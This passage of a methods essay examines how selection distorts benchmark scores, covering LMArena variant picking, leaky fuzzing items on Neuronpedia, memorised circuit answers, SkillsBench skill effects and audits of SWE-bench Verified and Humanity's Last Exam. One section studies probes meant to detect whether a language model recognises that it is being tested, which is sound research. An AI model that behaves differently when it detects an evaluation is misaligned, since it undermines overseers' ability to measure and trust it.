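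The two calculations measure different things. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, noise gives a rating a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical variants should then be rated about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and most of that would have to come from real differences between the variants. By the shrinkage formula, about 47 of the 50 points would remain in a new round of votes.

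LMArena is therefore right that the published rating is only slightly inflated, and it considers helping companies find their best variant part of a benchmark's job. But the real differences between variants still make comparisons between companies unfair. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with a weaker family of models overtook a stronger rival because it could pick the best of several variants while the rival submitted only one.

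Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a company that publishes the better of two ratings benefits from this noise.

Small errors matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model on the Arena won 58 per cent of its votes against the 20th, a gap of about 56 points. If the models in between were evenly spaced, a difference of 11 points would equal nearly four places. Hays and colleagues prove that a company can gain by submitting copies of a model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. This holds even when every copy is public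 and voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In their simulations, based on Arena data, one or a few copies raised some models' ranks substantially. They propose asking each company to rank its own models and, where the votes contradict that ranking, giving all the models involved the lowest of their scores.

LMArena's other defence is that the Arena keeps collecting votes, so the effect of early luck shrinks. If a rating pools all its votes, a score inflated by 11 points after 3,000 votes will be inflated by about 7 after another 2,000. LMArena said that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would label a score provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. This defence relies on fresh measurements, which a fixed file of scored snippets doesn't supply.

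### From 50,000 images to 40 snippets

Interpretability test sets are often much smaller. The formula for the best of k methods shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher picks the best of five methods that are all 80 per cent accurate:

| Test examples | Where such a number occurs | Inflation if s = 0.85 | Inflation if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.002 |
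| 1,000 | One probing task in *SAEBench* | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 200 | One feature in the tests by Paulo and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 40 | The "stop" feature | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 14 | One feature in *SAEBench* | 0.085 | 0.124 |

The last row is only approximate, because 14 yes-or-no answers don't follow a normal curve closely. Even so, picking the best of five on 14 texts distorts the result far more than picking the best of 1,000 on ImageNet.

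Reuse inflates averages over many features less than it inflates single-feature scores. The mean *SAEBench* score had a standard deviation of 0.004 across Chanin's runs, so picking the best of five equally good SAEs by this mean would overstate its score by only about 0.005. The case that reuse does little harm is therefore fairly strong for an SAE's overall score but weak for the score of any single feature.

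Small sets also reveal more information. The SQuAD leaderboard returned only overall scores on thousands of hidden questions, but the researcher with the "stop" feature can read all eight of the scorer's mistakes and rewrite her prompt to fix each one, which is much closer to training on the test set.

Similarity offers less protection when methods differ in kind. Two explainer prompts that use the same language model and scorer probably share most of their errors. A probe and a written description may not, since the probe can fail because it had too few training examples and the description because its wording is too broad. Mania and colleagues left open whether models are as similar outside image classification. A researcher can measure the similarity of any two methods by counting the examples on which both are right or both are wrong. With 40 snippets and an accuracy of 0.8, the standard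 error of the difference is 0.061 if s is 0.85 and 0.089 if the errors are independent.

The evidence on reuse is least relevant to test sets whose examples were chosen by score. In the studies of ImageNet and SQuAD, researchers had tuned their models for years, but nobody had picked the test examples by how a particular model scored on them. A set built from method A's failures favours method B even if nobody tuned A on it. A larger set would not reduce B's advantage, and the advantage might remain even if the two methods made similar errors. The language models that Phang and colleagues compared probably had much in common, yet a model nearly always fell in the ranking on examples filtered with its own pretrained version.

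## The case that fresh examples are not enough

A method's score on fresh examples is a fair estimate only of its score on other examples from the same source. If the way a source's test items are built reveals the answer, fresh items will reveal it too. Collecting more items makes the score more precise, but it still won't measure what the test was meant to measure.

### Marks that reveal the answer

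Chen found this flaw in the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, where scorers judge whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit a description. A typical stored run has 20 active snippets and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia cuts each active snippet to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3 per cent of them.

In an active snippet, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the snippet's maximum, so it always marks the peak. An inactive snippet has no activations, so the code marks random positions. But because it resets the random number generator each time, every inactive snippet in a run has marks in the same positions, which almost never include the centre.

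Anyone can therefore pass the test without reading the description, by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. This rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 1,001 stored runs. The language models that originally scored the same items were given the description and reached 0.838.

The 0.979 figure depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct. Neuronpedia stores the scorers' verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the actual version placed marks in inactive snippets differently, the rule would do worse. Inactive snippets have 3.6 marks on average, which would hit the centre about 21 per cent of the time if placed at random among 17 tokens. The rule would then be right on about 79 per cent of inactive snippets and 97 per cent of active ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88. That is still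 above 0.838, but the lead would no longer be significant in a run-by-run comparison (p = 0.16).

Counting the marks avoids this doubt. The code gives every inactive snippet in a run the same number of marks. That number is the average number of active tokens per active snippet, rounded up. Active snippets have fewer marks, 1.9 on average, because weakly active tokens fall below the 0.3 cutoff and are left unmarked. A rule that answers "no" when a snippet has the same number of marks as the inactive snippets, and "yes" otherwise, scores 0.969 without using the marks' positions.

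Other pipelines have different versions of the problem. In Neuronpedia's newer runs for the Gemma 2 model, snippets are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so checking the centre is little better than guessing, but counting marks still works. EleutherAI's delphi no longer centres its snippets by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in an inactive snippet and rarely marks that token in an active one.

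| Fuzzing items | Rule for answering "yes" | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models' balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks differs from the inactive snippets' | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 | Number of marks differs from the inactive snippets' | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi | 25th token is unmarked | 0.978 | no stored scores |

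The Gemma row is based on only 27 runs for 12 features. *SAEBench* also centres its snippets, but it uses detection, which shows them without marks, so these rules, which rely on marks, cannot be applied.

A cue in the data doesn't prove that the scorers used it. Chen looked at the few items in the first 50 features where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. The models accepted nine or ten of the 11 active snippets whose centre was unmarked and rejected all five inactive snippets whose centre was marked, so they don't seem to have followed the centre mark. It is harder to rule out that they used the number of marks, because they did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked better. But that could also be because both the models and counting do well on features that fire sharply.

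A scorer trained on such data can do fairly well without any descriptions. Chen trained a small model on snippets and descriptions from 360 features to predict which tokens fire, then tested it on 100 other features, where it reached a correlation of 0.526. The test was clean by the usual standard, since no feature appeared in both training and testing. Yet the same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83 per cent of that score. The model trained with descriptions did use them, because it kept only 31 per cent of its score when Chen shuffled them. Its correlation fell from 0.526 to 0.193 on new windows of ordinary web text. The cropping may explain some of that fall, but the new windows were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive text.

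### Credit for picking the right texts

OpenAI's 2023 data for GPT-2 neurons has no fuzzing marks, because it uses simulation. Each neuron's test set mixes texts that activate it strongly with random ones, and the published files list the five strongest first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, this gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

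GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue, and Chen thought of the rule only after examining the data. The comparison is still informative because the rule knows nothing about individual words. It scores well because the correlation pools the tokens of all the texts, and so rewards a prediction for picking out the right texts as well as the right tokens. The two contributions add up:

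r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between those averages. The ratio η is the standard deviation of the true text averages divided by the standard deviation of all the true activations, and η̂ is the same ratio for the predictions. If a prediction is constant within each text, η̂ is 1, the first term disappears, and r can't exceed η. In OpenAI's data η averages 0.288, so predictions that match each text's average activation could reach 0.288 without indicating where in the text the neuron fires.

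A description such as "medical writing" should pick out medical texts, so some of this credit is deserved. But the amount of credit depends on how many strongly activating texts the researcher puts in the test set. Reporting both r and r_w shows how much of a score comes from locating the right tokens.

### Building items without the cues

Joining snippets does not remove the position cue. When Chen joined four stored snippets into one passage, the peaks moved from the centre to the centres of the four pieces. A rule that predicted activity at those four points scored 0.496, slightly more than a scorer that read the descriptions did.

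Cutting new 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position in each, solved the problem. Predicting activity at the centre then scored 0.003, and even the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015. Chen discarded a first set of windows because the peaks had clustered near both ends. The activations also have to be computed with GPT-2's special start-of-text token. Without it, the first real word accounted for a median of 84 per cent of the SAE's total activation, and the recomputed values had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's.

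For fuzzing, the remedy follows from a bound on any rule that reads only the marks:

BA ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive snippets, meaning the largest difference in how often any property of the marks occurs in the two groups. If "has exactly four marks" is true of every inactive snippet and no active one, D is 1 and a rule that uses only the marks can score perfectly. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, D is 0 and every rule of this kind scores 0.5. A researcher can make the distributions match by copying the marks of each active snippet onto an inactive snippet of the same length. Chen derived this fix but did not build or test items that use it.

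Both repairs only address cues that someone has already noticed. As a more general safeguard, Chen recommends reporting every score with two comparisons. The first is the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, on the same items. The second is the scorer's own result when each feature is given another feature's description. A score counts as evidence about the description only if it beats the rule's score and falls to that level or below when the descriptions are shuffled.

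At least one scorer meets this standard on the new windows. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answer options instead of writing text, reached an average correlation of 0.331 over 49 features, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from locating the right tokens within a window. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it was using them too. But its score was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.171 of a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature. Descriptions do carry information that a scorer can use, but Chen's test did not show that the cues also change which features rank highest.

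Another way to avoid the cues is to stop using stored snippets. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a language model the description and has it write five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. It then runs all ten through the model that contains the feature. The description passes if the feature's peak activation averages higher across the first five than across the other five. No crop or mark can give away the answer, because the result depends on how strongly the feature activates.

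But this test is easy to pass. For the "stop" feature, the overly broad description "the word stop" would pass if one of the five texts happened to contain "don't stop" and the neutral texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI points out the opposite problem, that a language model might write only "don't stop" examples and never test "won't stop". A large enough corpus of real text would include both.

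### Different text, different concept

Anyone who uses natural text to interpret a unit by its activations must first choose a dataset, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a page of course notes, points out. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much that choice can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found that a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, can appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same illusion arose for linear combinations of activations.

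A researcher who uses only one corpus may see one clear pattern and confirm it on any number of fresh sentences from that corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the corpora, which each cover a narrow range of English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. If sentences on the same subject lie close together, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent it. Testing the interpretation on a different corpus could expose the illusion.

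A small sample can mislead about SAE features as well as about older models like BERT, even though researchers developed SAEs partly to find units with a single meaning. *From Input to Output* (2026) placed candidate tokens in short fixed sentence templates and measured which ones activated a feature. For one feature, the programming keyword "endforeach" was the strongest token in five of six templates and the second strongest in the sixth, but it appeared in none of the examples that Neuronpedia displays for that feature. The keyword may well occur in the corpus, but anyone describing the feature from the displayed examples would have missed it, and a test on similar examples would not have revealed the omission.

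One reply is that studying top examples is legitimate if the claim is about strong activation. Most features rarely fire, so a random sample of ordinary text may contain no active examples, and Bau Lab notes that explainers also do better with strongly activating texts than with random ones. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in 2023. It reported more than 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and took that score to mean that an explanation accounts for most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI also warned that even these explanations could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

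This reply works if researchers keep to the narrow claim and name the corpus. Fresh snippets from the same text can properly test the claim that "in this web text, the feature's strongest activations are on 'stop' after a negation", but that test doesn't support the broader claim that "this feature represents 'stop' after a negation". In practice, people search for features by their short labels, which usually leave out the corpus and the activation level. The reply also doesn't cover fuzzing items with telltale marks, because those items can't test even the narrow claim.

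### A probe score that depends on the prompt

For some probes, the equivalent of the corpus is the wording of a prompt. Several groups have tried to detect whether a language model recognises that somebody is testing it. They average the model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, average them again over prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtract one from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations. They then measure how well it separates new test items from ordinary requests:

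score = largest value of |AUC − 0.5| over all the model's layers

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so if there were only one layer, a direction that carries no information would score close to zero. Researchers have compared these scores across models to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the wording around them. He wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, score correlated positively with model size for 21 combinations and negatively for 15. With one evaluation wording held fixed, changing the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

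More test items wouldn't have settled the matter. If researchers average over k wordings and n blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

R = M / (M + W/k + I/n + E/(kn))

where M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, W the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I the variance from models responding differently to different items, and E the rest. In Noël's data W was 13.4 times as large as I. With one wording, R could not rise above 0.021 however many items he added. With the number of items fixed, adding wordings could raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would bring R to the conventional 0.80. With the smaller differences he measured himself, no number of wordings would be enough.

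These figures come from four models in one family. Wording also mattered more than items in two other families, but the sizes of the effects varied, and R for a single-wording design ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families.

Noël also asked how well a direction with no meaning would score. He used a direction that Manek had published in 2026, built from 204 questions. Each question came in two versions with the answer letter swapped, and the direction was the average difference in activations between them. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random:

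d = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i. The flips keep the prompts and the search over layers but scramble the labels, so the direction no longer represents anything about evaluation. The scrambled direction still scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published value, depending on the model and the prompt format. In two of the eight cases, it scored higher than the real direction.

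Taking the best of 24 or more layers gives almost any direction a score above zero. The test set also makes high scores easy to get. Its 400 items were separate from the prompts used to build the direction, but the "evaluation" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. A direction that responds to question format would score well on these items even if it had no connection to awareness of being tested.

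These results don't show that models can't tell when they are being tested, and Noël doesn't claim that they do. One published correlation between score and model size, across 15 models, fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when he subtracted the contribution of the search over layers, though he could not run the sign-flipping check on those models. He recommends reporting the score for every wording, along with the score of a meaningless direction processed in the same way.

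### Circuits whose answers are already published

An interpretability agent can also know the answer before it sees any test item. Haklay and colleagues graded their agent against published analyses of six tasks, counting indirect object identification (IOI) once for each of two models:

| Task | Model | Components in the circuit | Groups described by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
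| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than (completing a span of years) | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking (which box holds which item) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

GPT-5 acted as the judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the experts' groups. The greater-than task has only two groups, so random matching would be right half the time.

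To test for recall, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.1 the name of the IOI circuit and one example sentence, without web access or experimental results, and asked for the circuit's heads and their roles. Claude named all the published heads in the groups that copy the right name, suppress the wrong one, attend to the previous token or continue a repeated pattern. For the group that detects repeated words, it named the three published heads and two wrong ones. GPT-5's recall was less complete and less accurate. It named two of the main name-copying heads but assigned two of the repeated-word heads to the previous-token group.

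Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit and could not name its heads, but it still guessed a procedure broadly like the published one, because there are few sensible ways to look up what is in a box. An agent can therefore score well on a circuit it has never read about without learning much from its experiments.

New prompts don't help with either problem. For instance, the private test set in *MIB* uses new names and objects for indirect object identification (IOI), but the same attention heads perform the task whatever the names are, and Claude has already learned which heads those are.

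Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by corrupting the experimental results before Claude saw them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The IOI experiment used α = 0 and six values from 0.5 to 1, with three runs at each value. Accuracy fell sharply only when α was above 0.7. Below that, Claude was either relying on memory or still able to find the real pattern despite the noise.

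The second explanation is plausible. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right name and α is 0.7, the name keeps about 0.27 and a random word gets about 0.63, so any single result is misleading. But Claude began with results for ten prompts. If the researchers scrambled each result separately, the right name would have about 0.27 every time, while the 0.63 would land on a different kind of word in each prompt. A reader could work out the pattern by comparing all ten, and could do so more easily if they already knew the published answer. The experiment therefore can't rule out some help from memory. Repeating it on an unpublished circuit would be a better test.

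The published answers also contain mistakes. One head in Pythia-160M is labelled a "previous token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts. In the entity-tracking circuit, a head that supposedly retrieves the correct object attended most to that object in 2 per cent of 500 examples. An agent that described these heads accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts' labels.

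### Grading a circuit by swapping its parts

To avoid relying on published answers, Haklay and colleagues propose checking an agent's groups against the model itself. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. An attention head has one set of weights that decides where it looks (KQ) and another that decides what it copies from there (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between two heads is

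distance = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

They measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples, then calculated how tightly the agent's groups hold together. For a head whose average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, the silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The measure is positive when a head is closer to its own group than to any other. The researchers averaged it over all the heads in each of five circuits and left out the greater-than circuit.

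| Who made the groups | Average silhouette score, lowest to highest circuit |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| The agent, averaged over runs | −0.13 to 0.07 |

The measure separates expert groups from random ones in every circuit, although the experts' groups scored only 0.02 in the coloured-objects circuit, which is a weak result. In four of the five circuits, the agent's higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the experts. In the fifth, the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

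An agent gains nothing under this measure by repeating a published grouping that is wrong, but if the grouping is right, reciting it scores as well as discovering it. The measure also does not score the written descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and give every group the wrong explanation without lowering its score. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

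## How large the distortion is when items are picked by earlier results

Researchers can measure a selection effect directly when they know which rule picked the items and have additional scores for the same items. The clearest measurements come from tests of language models and coding agents rather than from interpretability. Coding agents are language models that write and run code on their own. The SkillsBench benchmark tests whether these agents do better with "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open during a task.

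Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 public SkillsBench runs. They sorted the runs into 1,421 cells. Each cell covers one agent set-up on one task, with up to three runs using the skill and up to three without it. A cell's effect is its average score with the skill minus its average score without it. Skills raised scores by 18.7 points on average, but 169 cells showed a loss. Other researchers had begun to use such losses to decide which skills to withhold from an agent.

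### Choosing on some runs and checking on others

To find out how much of these losses was luck, Zhang and Long took the 1,202 cells that had at least two runs with the skill and two without. In each cell they set aside one of each at random. They picked cells using only the remaining runs and measured the effect in the pairs they had set aside, averaging the results over 2,000 random splits.

| Rule for picking cells | Cells per split | Effect on the runs used to pick | Effect on the held-out pair | 95% interval for the held-out effect |
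|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.8 without the skill | about 279 | −16.1 | −0.5 | −4.0 to +3.1 |
| Lower score with the skill than without | about 123 | −56.2 | −9.9 | −16.8 to −2.7 |

The 2,000 splits reshuffle the same runs, so using many of them reduces the effect of chance in any one split without adding evidence. Zhang and Long computed the intervals by resampling whole tasks, so the intervals show how much the averages might change with a different set of tasks.

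The apparent harm almost vanished among the cells that scored high without the skill. Suppose an agent passes a task 70 per cent of the time whether or not it has the skill. Two runs without the skill will both pass 49 per cent of the time. When they do, the cell enters the high-scoring group with a score of 1, while its runs with the skill still average 0.7. The skill then seems to lower the score by 30 points, although it does nothing. In the held-out pair, the runs with and without the skill both average 0.7, so the loss disappears.

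The held-out effect in this group was close to zero, well below the overall average of 18.7, because the rule also picked tasks that really were easy for the agent, where a skill has little room to help. The interval still includes a loss of up to four points.

Results differed for cells picked for an apparent loss. Their average was −56.2, but a loss usually had to be at least 50 points to appear at all, because 95 per cent of runs scored exactly 0 or 1 and at most two runs were left on each side. In the held-out pairs, 26 per cent of these cells showed a loss again, 18 per cent showed a gain and the rest tied. Zhang and Long conclude that the losses were not pure noise, since the whole interval lies below zero.

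Some skills may really have hurt some agents, or runs on the same side of a cell may have shared an accident, such as a failure of the service the agent depended on. Such an accident would also have affected the held-out run, so the data can't separate it from real harm. Zhang and Long also warn against treating 9.9 divided by 56.2 as the real share of the loss, because the group mixes cells with different kinds of effect.

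If the apparent losses had carried no information about the cells, the held-out effect should have been near the average for comparable cells, not near zero. That average is probably positive but below 18.7, because a cell can show a loss only if the agent sometimes succeeds without the skill, and such cells have less to gain. So the rule did select cells where skills help less than usual, but it exaggerated their losses by 46 points.

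Individual tasks were just as unstable. On one task, clustering images of clouds on Mars, the same skill files raised scores by 38.1 points across seven cells in an early batch of runs and lowered them by 28.2 points across 13 cells in a later batch. Of the 13 tasks that had a negative effect overall and appeared in both batches, eight changed sign between them. The batches used different agents, which may explain some of the reversals better than luck does. But after correction for multiple tests, none of the 83 tasks showed a significant loss, while 26 showed a significant gain. The tests could easily have missed moderate harm, since Zhang and Long estimate that, with three runs on each side, a task's true loss would have to exceed about 24 points to have a good chance of being detected.

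### Acting on the same noisy scores

Double dipping can also make a useless policy look effective. Zhang and Long tested a policy of withholding the skill whenever the agent scored at least 0.8 without it. Graded on the recorded runs, this policy beat always loading the skill by 2.9 points.

They then shuffled the "with" and "without" labels inside each cell, which removes any real effect of the skill. After the shuffle, the policy appeared to gain 4.5 points, but on held-out runs it gained 0.1, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.9. The false gain comes from using the same runs to set the policy and to score it. A lucky pass without the skill leads the policy to withhold it, and the same pass then counts toward the policy's score.

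A bolder policy, which takes whichever side scored higher in each cell, appeared to gain 5.2 points on the recorded runs and 9.7 on the shuffled ones. On held-out runs it lost 1.6 points, because in cells where the two sides had tied, it dropped skills that would have helped. Zhang and Long chose the settings of their policies while all the runs were visible, so even the held-out runs were not untouched data. Choosing settings this way would normally favour the policies, which makes the lack of any clear gain stronger evidence against them.

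Shuffling also shows that if there were no real effect, noise would have produced about 328 losses, more than the 169 observed. A count of negative results is therefore a poor measure of harm unless it is compared with the number expected by chance.

### Auditing the problems that a model failed

Selection can also distort an estimate of how many test items are broken. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model must write a fix, which counts as correct only if it passes tests the model can't see. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024.

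OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI picked them because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). In about 49, the tests demanded details that the description didn't require. For example, one test imported a function by a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In about 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. The other seven had assorted faults.

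The 59.4 per cent applies to the audited problems and can't be extended to the whole set. Tests that reject correct fixes make models fail, so they are bound to be common among the problems a model fails. If all of the other 362 problems were sound, the rate for the whole set would be

82 / 500 = 16.4 per cent

This is the minimum, if the engineers' judgements are right. If 5 per cent of the unaudited problems were also flawed, the total would be about 100 problems, or 20 per cent. OpenAI would have to audit a random sample of the other 362 to estimate the true rate.

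Failures are still a sensible place to look for flaws. At a rate of 16.4 per cent, a random sample of 138 problems would have contained about 23 flawed ones instead of 82. This concentration of flaws also makes failures a poor sample for estimating how common flaws are overall.

Suppose somebody now repairs the flawed tests and grades the same recorded fixes again. A model's correct number of passes is

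correct passes = recorded passes + good fixes rejected − bad fixes accepted

Rechecking only the failures can reveal good fixes that were rejected but not bad fixes that were accepted, so the score can rise but can't fall. In an invented example, a model passes 400 of 500 problems, or 80 per cent. Forty of the failures were good fixes and 30 of the passes were bad ones, so the correct count is 410, or 82 per cent. Correcting only the failures raises the score to 440, or 88 per cent, which is six points too high, when the original score was only two points too low.

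If the model attempts the problems again, regression to the mean can also raise its score. This effect is smaller for problems it failed in nearly all of 64 runs than for problems it tried only once.

Undeserved passes do occur on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed knowledge of the software release that introduced it. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had been trained on the material. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, rather than proposing to repair the 82 problems.

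### Building a test from questions that models failed

To build Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked experts for questions at the limit of human knowledge and accepted only those that current models failed. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), every screening model had to fail a question with an exact answer, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The screening models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The public test has 2,500 questions.

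Every screening model had therefore scored zero on the exact-answer questions when contributors submitted them. The first four models later scored above zero on the finished test, with GPT-4o at 2.7 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6 and o1 at 8.0. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the models' answers. They kept such questions rather than filtering more strictly, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

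These scores limit how large the effect of luck in the screening can be. If o1 gets 8 per cent right on a new attempt, bad luck in the first attempt can have lowered its score by at most 8 points, and for the other three models the limit is below 5. The real effect could be smaller, because the rule allowed one model to answer each multiple-choice question correctly. These questions make up 24 per cent of the test and the four scores add up to only 19.4, so the allowance could in principle account for all four scores. That would require most of the multiple-choice questions to have been answered correctly by one of the four models at the screening.

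Luck therefore explains little of the low scores, and the screening models failed most of these questions again. But repeated failure doesn't prove that a question is hard. If the recorded answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong every time.

Screening for questions that models fail increases the share with wrong answers of this kind. Suppose that 5 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong answer on file, and that the models fail 15 per cent of the sound questions and 95 per cent of the faulty ones. About 19 per cent of all questions then get through, or about 13,000 out of 70,000, and a quarter of those have a wrong answer on file, which is five times the original rate. The percentages are invented, and contributors may have tried several versions of one question, but screening raises the error rate whenever models fail faulty questions more often than sound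 ones.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a check by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for literature research. FutureHouse found that about 29 per cent of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that published research contradicts or shows to be misleading. Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

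The organisers' own audits gave lower figures. Phan and colleagues had experts examine a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems, and then audited another 200. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4 per cent of the public answers. The figure was about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health, and 25 per cent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18 and 29 per cent may come from how the reviewers counted disagreement.

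### What repairing the exam revealed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

To measure the effect on scores, they compared seven models on the original and revised versions of the text-only questions. Where they had changed the question or its answer, accuracy rose from between 8 and 20 per cent to between 43 and 52. Over the full set it rose by about 8 to 12 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 10.0 on the full set. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up

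10.0 / 38.0 ≈ 26 per cent

of the text-only test. The other models give similar shares, between 24 and 29 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2's accuracy is about 40 per cent on the unchanged questions and 52 per cent on the repaired ones. All seven models did better on the repaired questions, in one case by almost 20 points. The screening would produce this gap, because a sound question had to be hard enough for the models to fail it, whereas a question with a wrong recorded answer could get in however easy it was. Repaired questions would therefore tend to be easier. Some of the unchanged questions are also in the uncertain group and may still have wrong answers, which would lower the scores on the unchanged set.

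The repairs may also have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues could send a question back for another review if several strong models consistently failed it, and their prompt for proposing corrections included earlier model responses. If any of the seven graded models supplied those responses, its mistakes could have influenced the new answers. However, experts made the final decisions, and the team did not treat agreement between models as proof that an answer was right. The gain from correcting the test is therefore probably real but somewhat overstated.

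Models scored low on HLE in early 2025 because the questions were hard for the screening models, many questions had faulty answers, and bad luck in the screening lowered scores by a few points. Running the models again removes only the effect of that bad luck.

### What makes the distortion large or small

In SkillsBench, repeating the measurement moved a group's average by 46 points, while in HLE it moved the screening models' scores by at most 8 points. Much of the difference comes from how noisy each item's score was. Whether a SkillsBench cell was picked depended on one or two runs on each side, and many agents sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Most HLE questions were so hard for the screening models, or so faulty, that a second attempt gave the same result.

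The earlier example of methods A and B, whose success probabilities followed Beta(2, 2), can be extended to repeated runs. Suppose a researcher keeps only the items that A failed in every one of k runs:

| Runs failed (k) | Share of items kept | Score on those runs | Expected score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 14% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.8% | 0 | 0.10 |

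More runs make the old score of zero more accurate, but they also make the kept items less like the full collection, where A scores 0.50.

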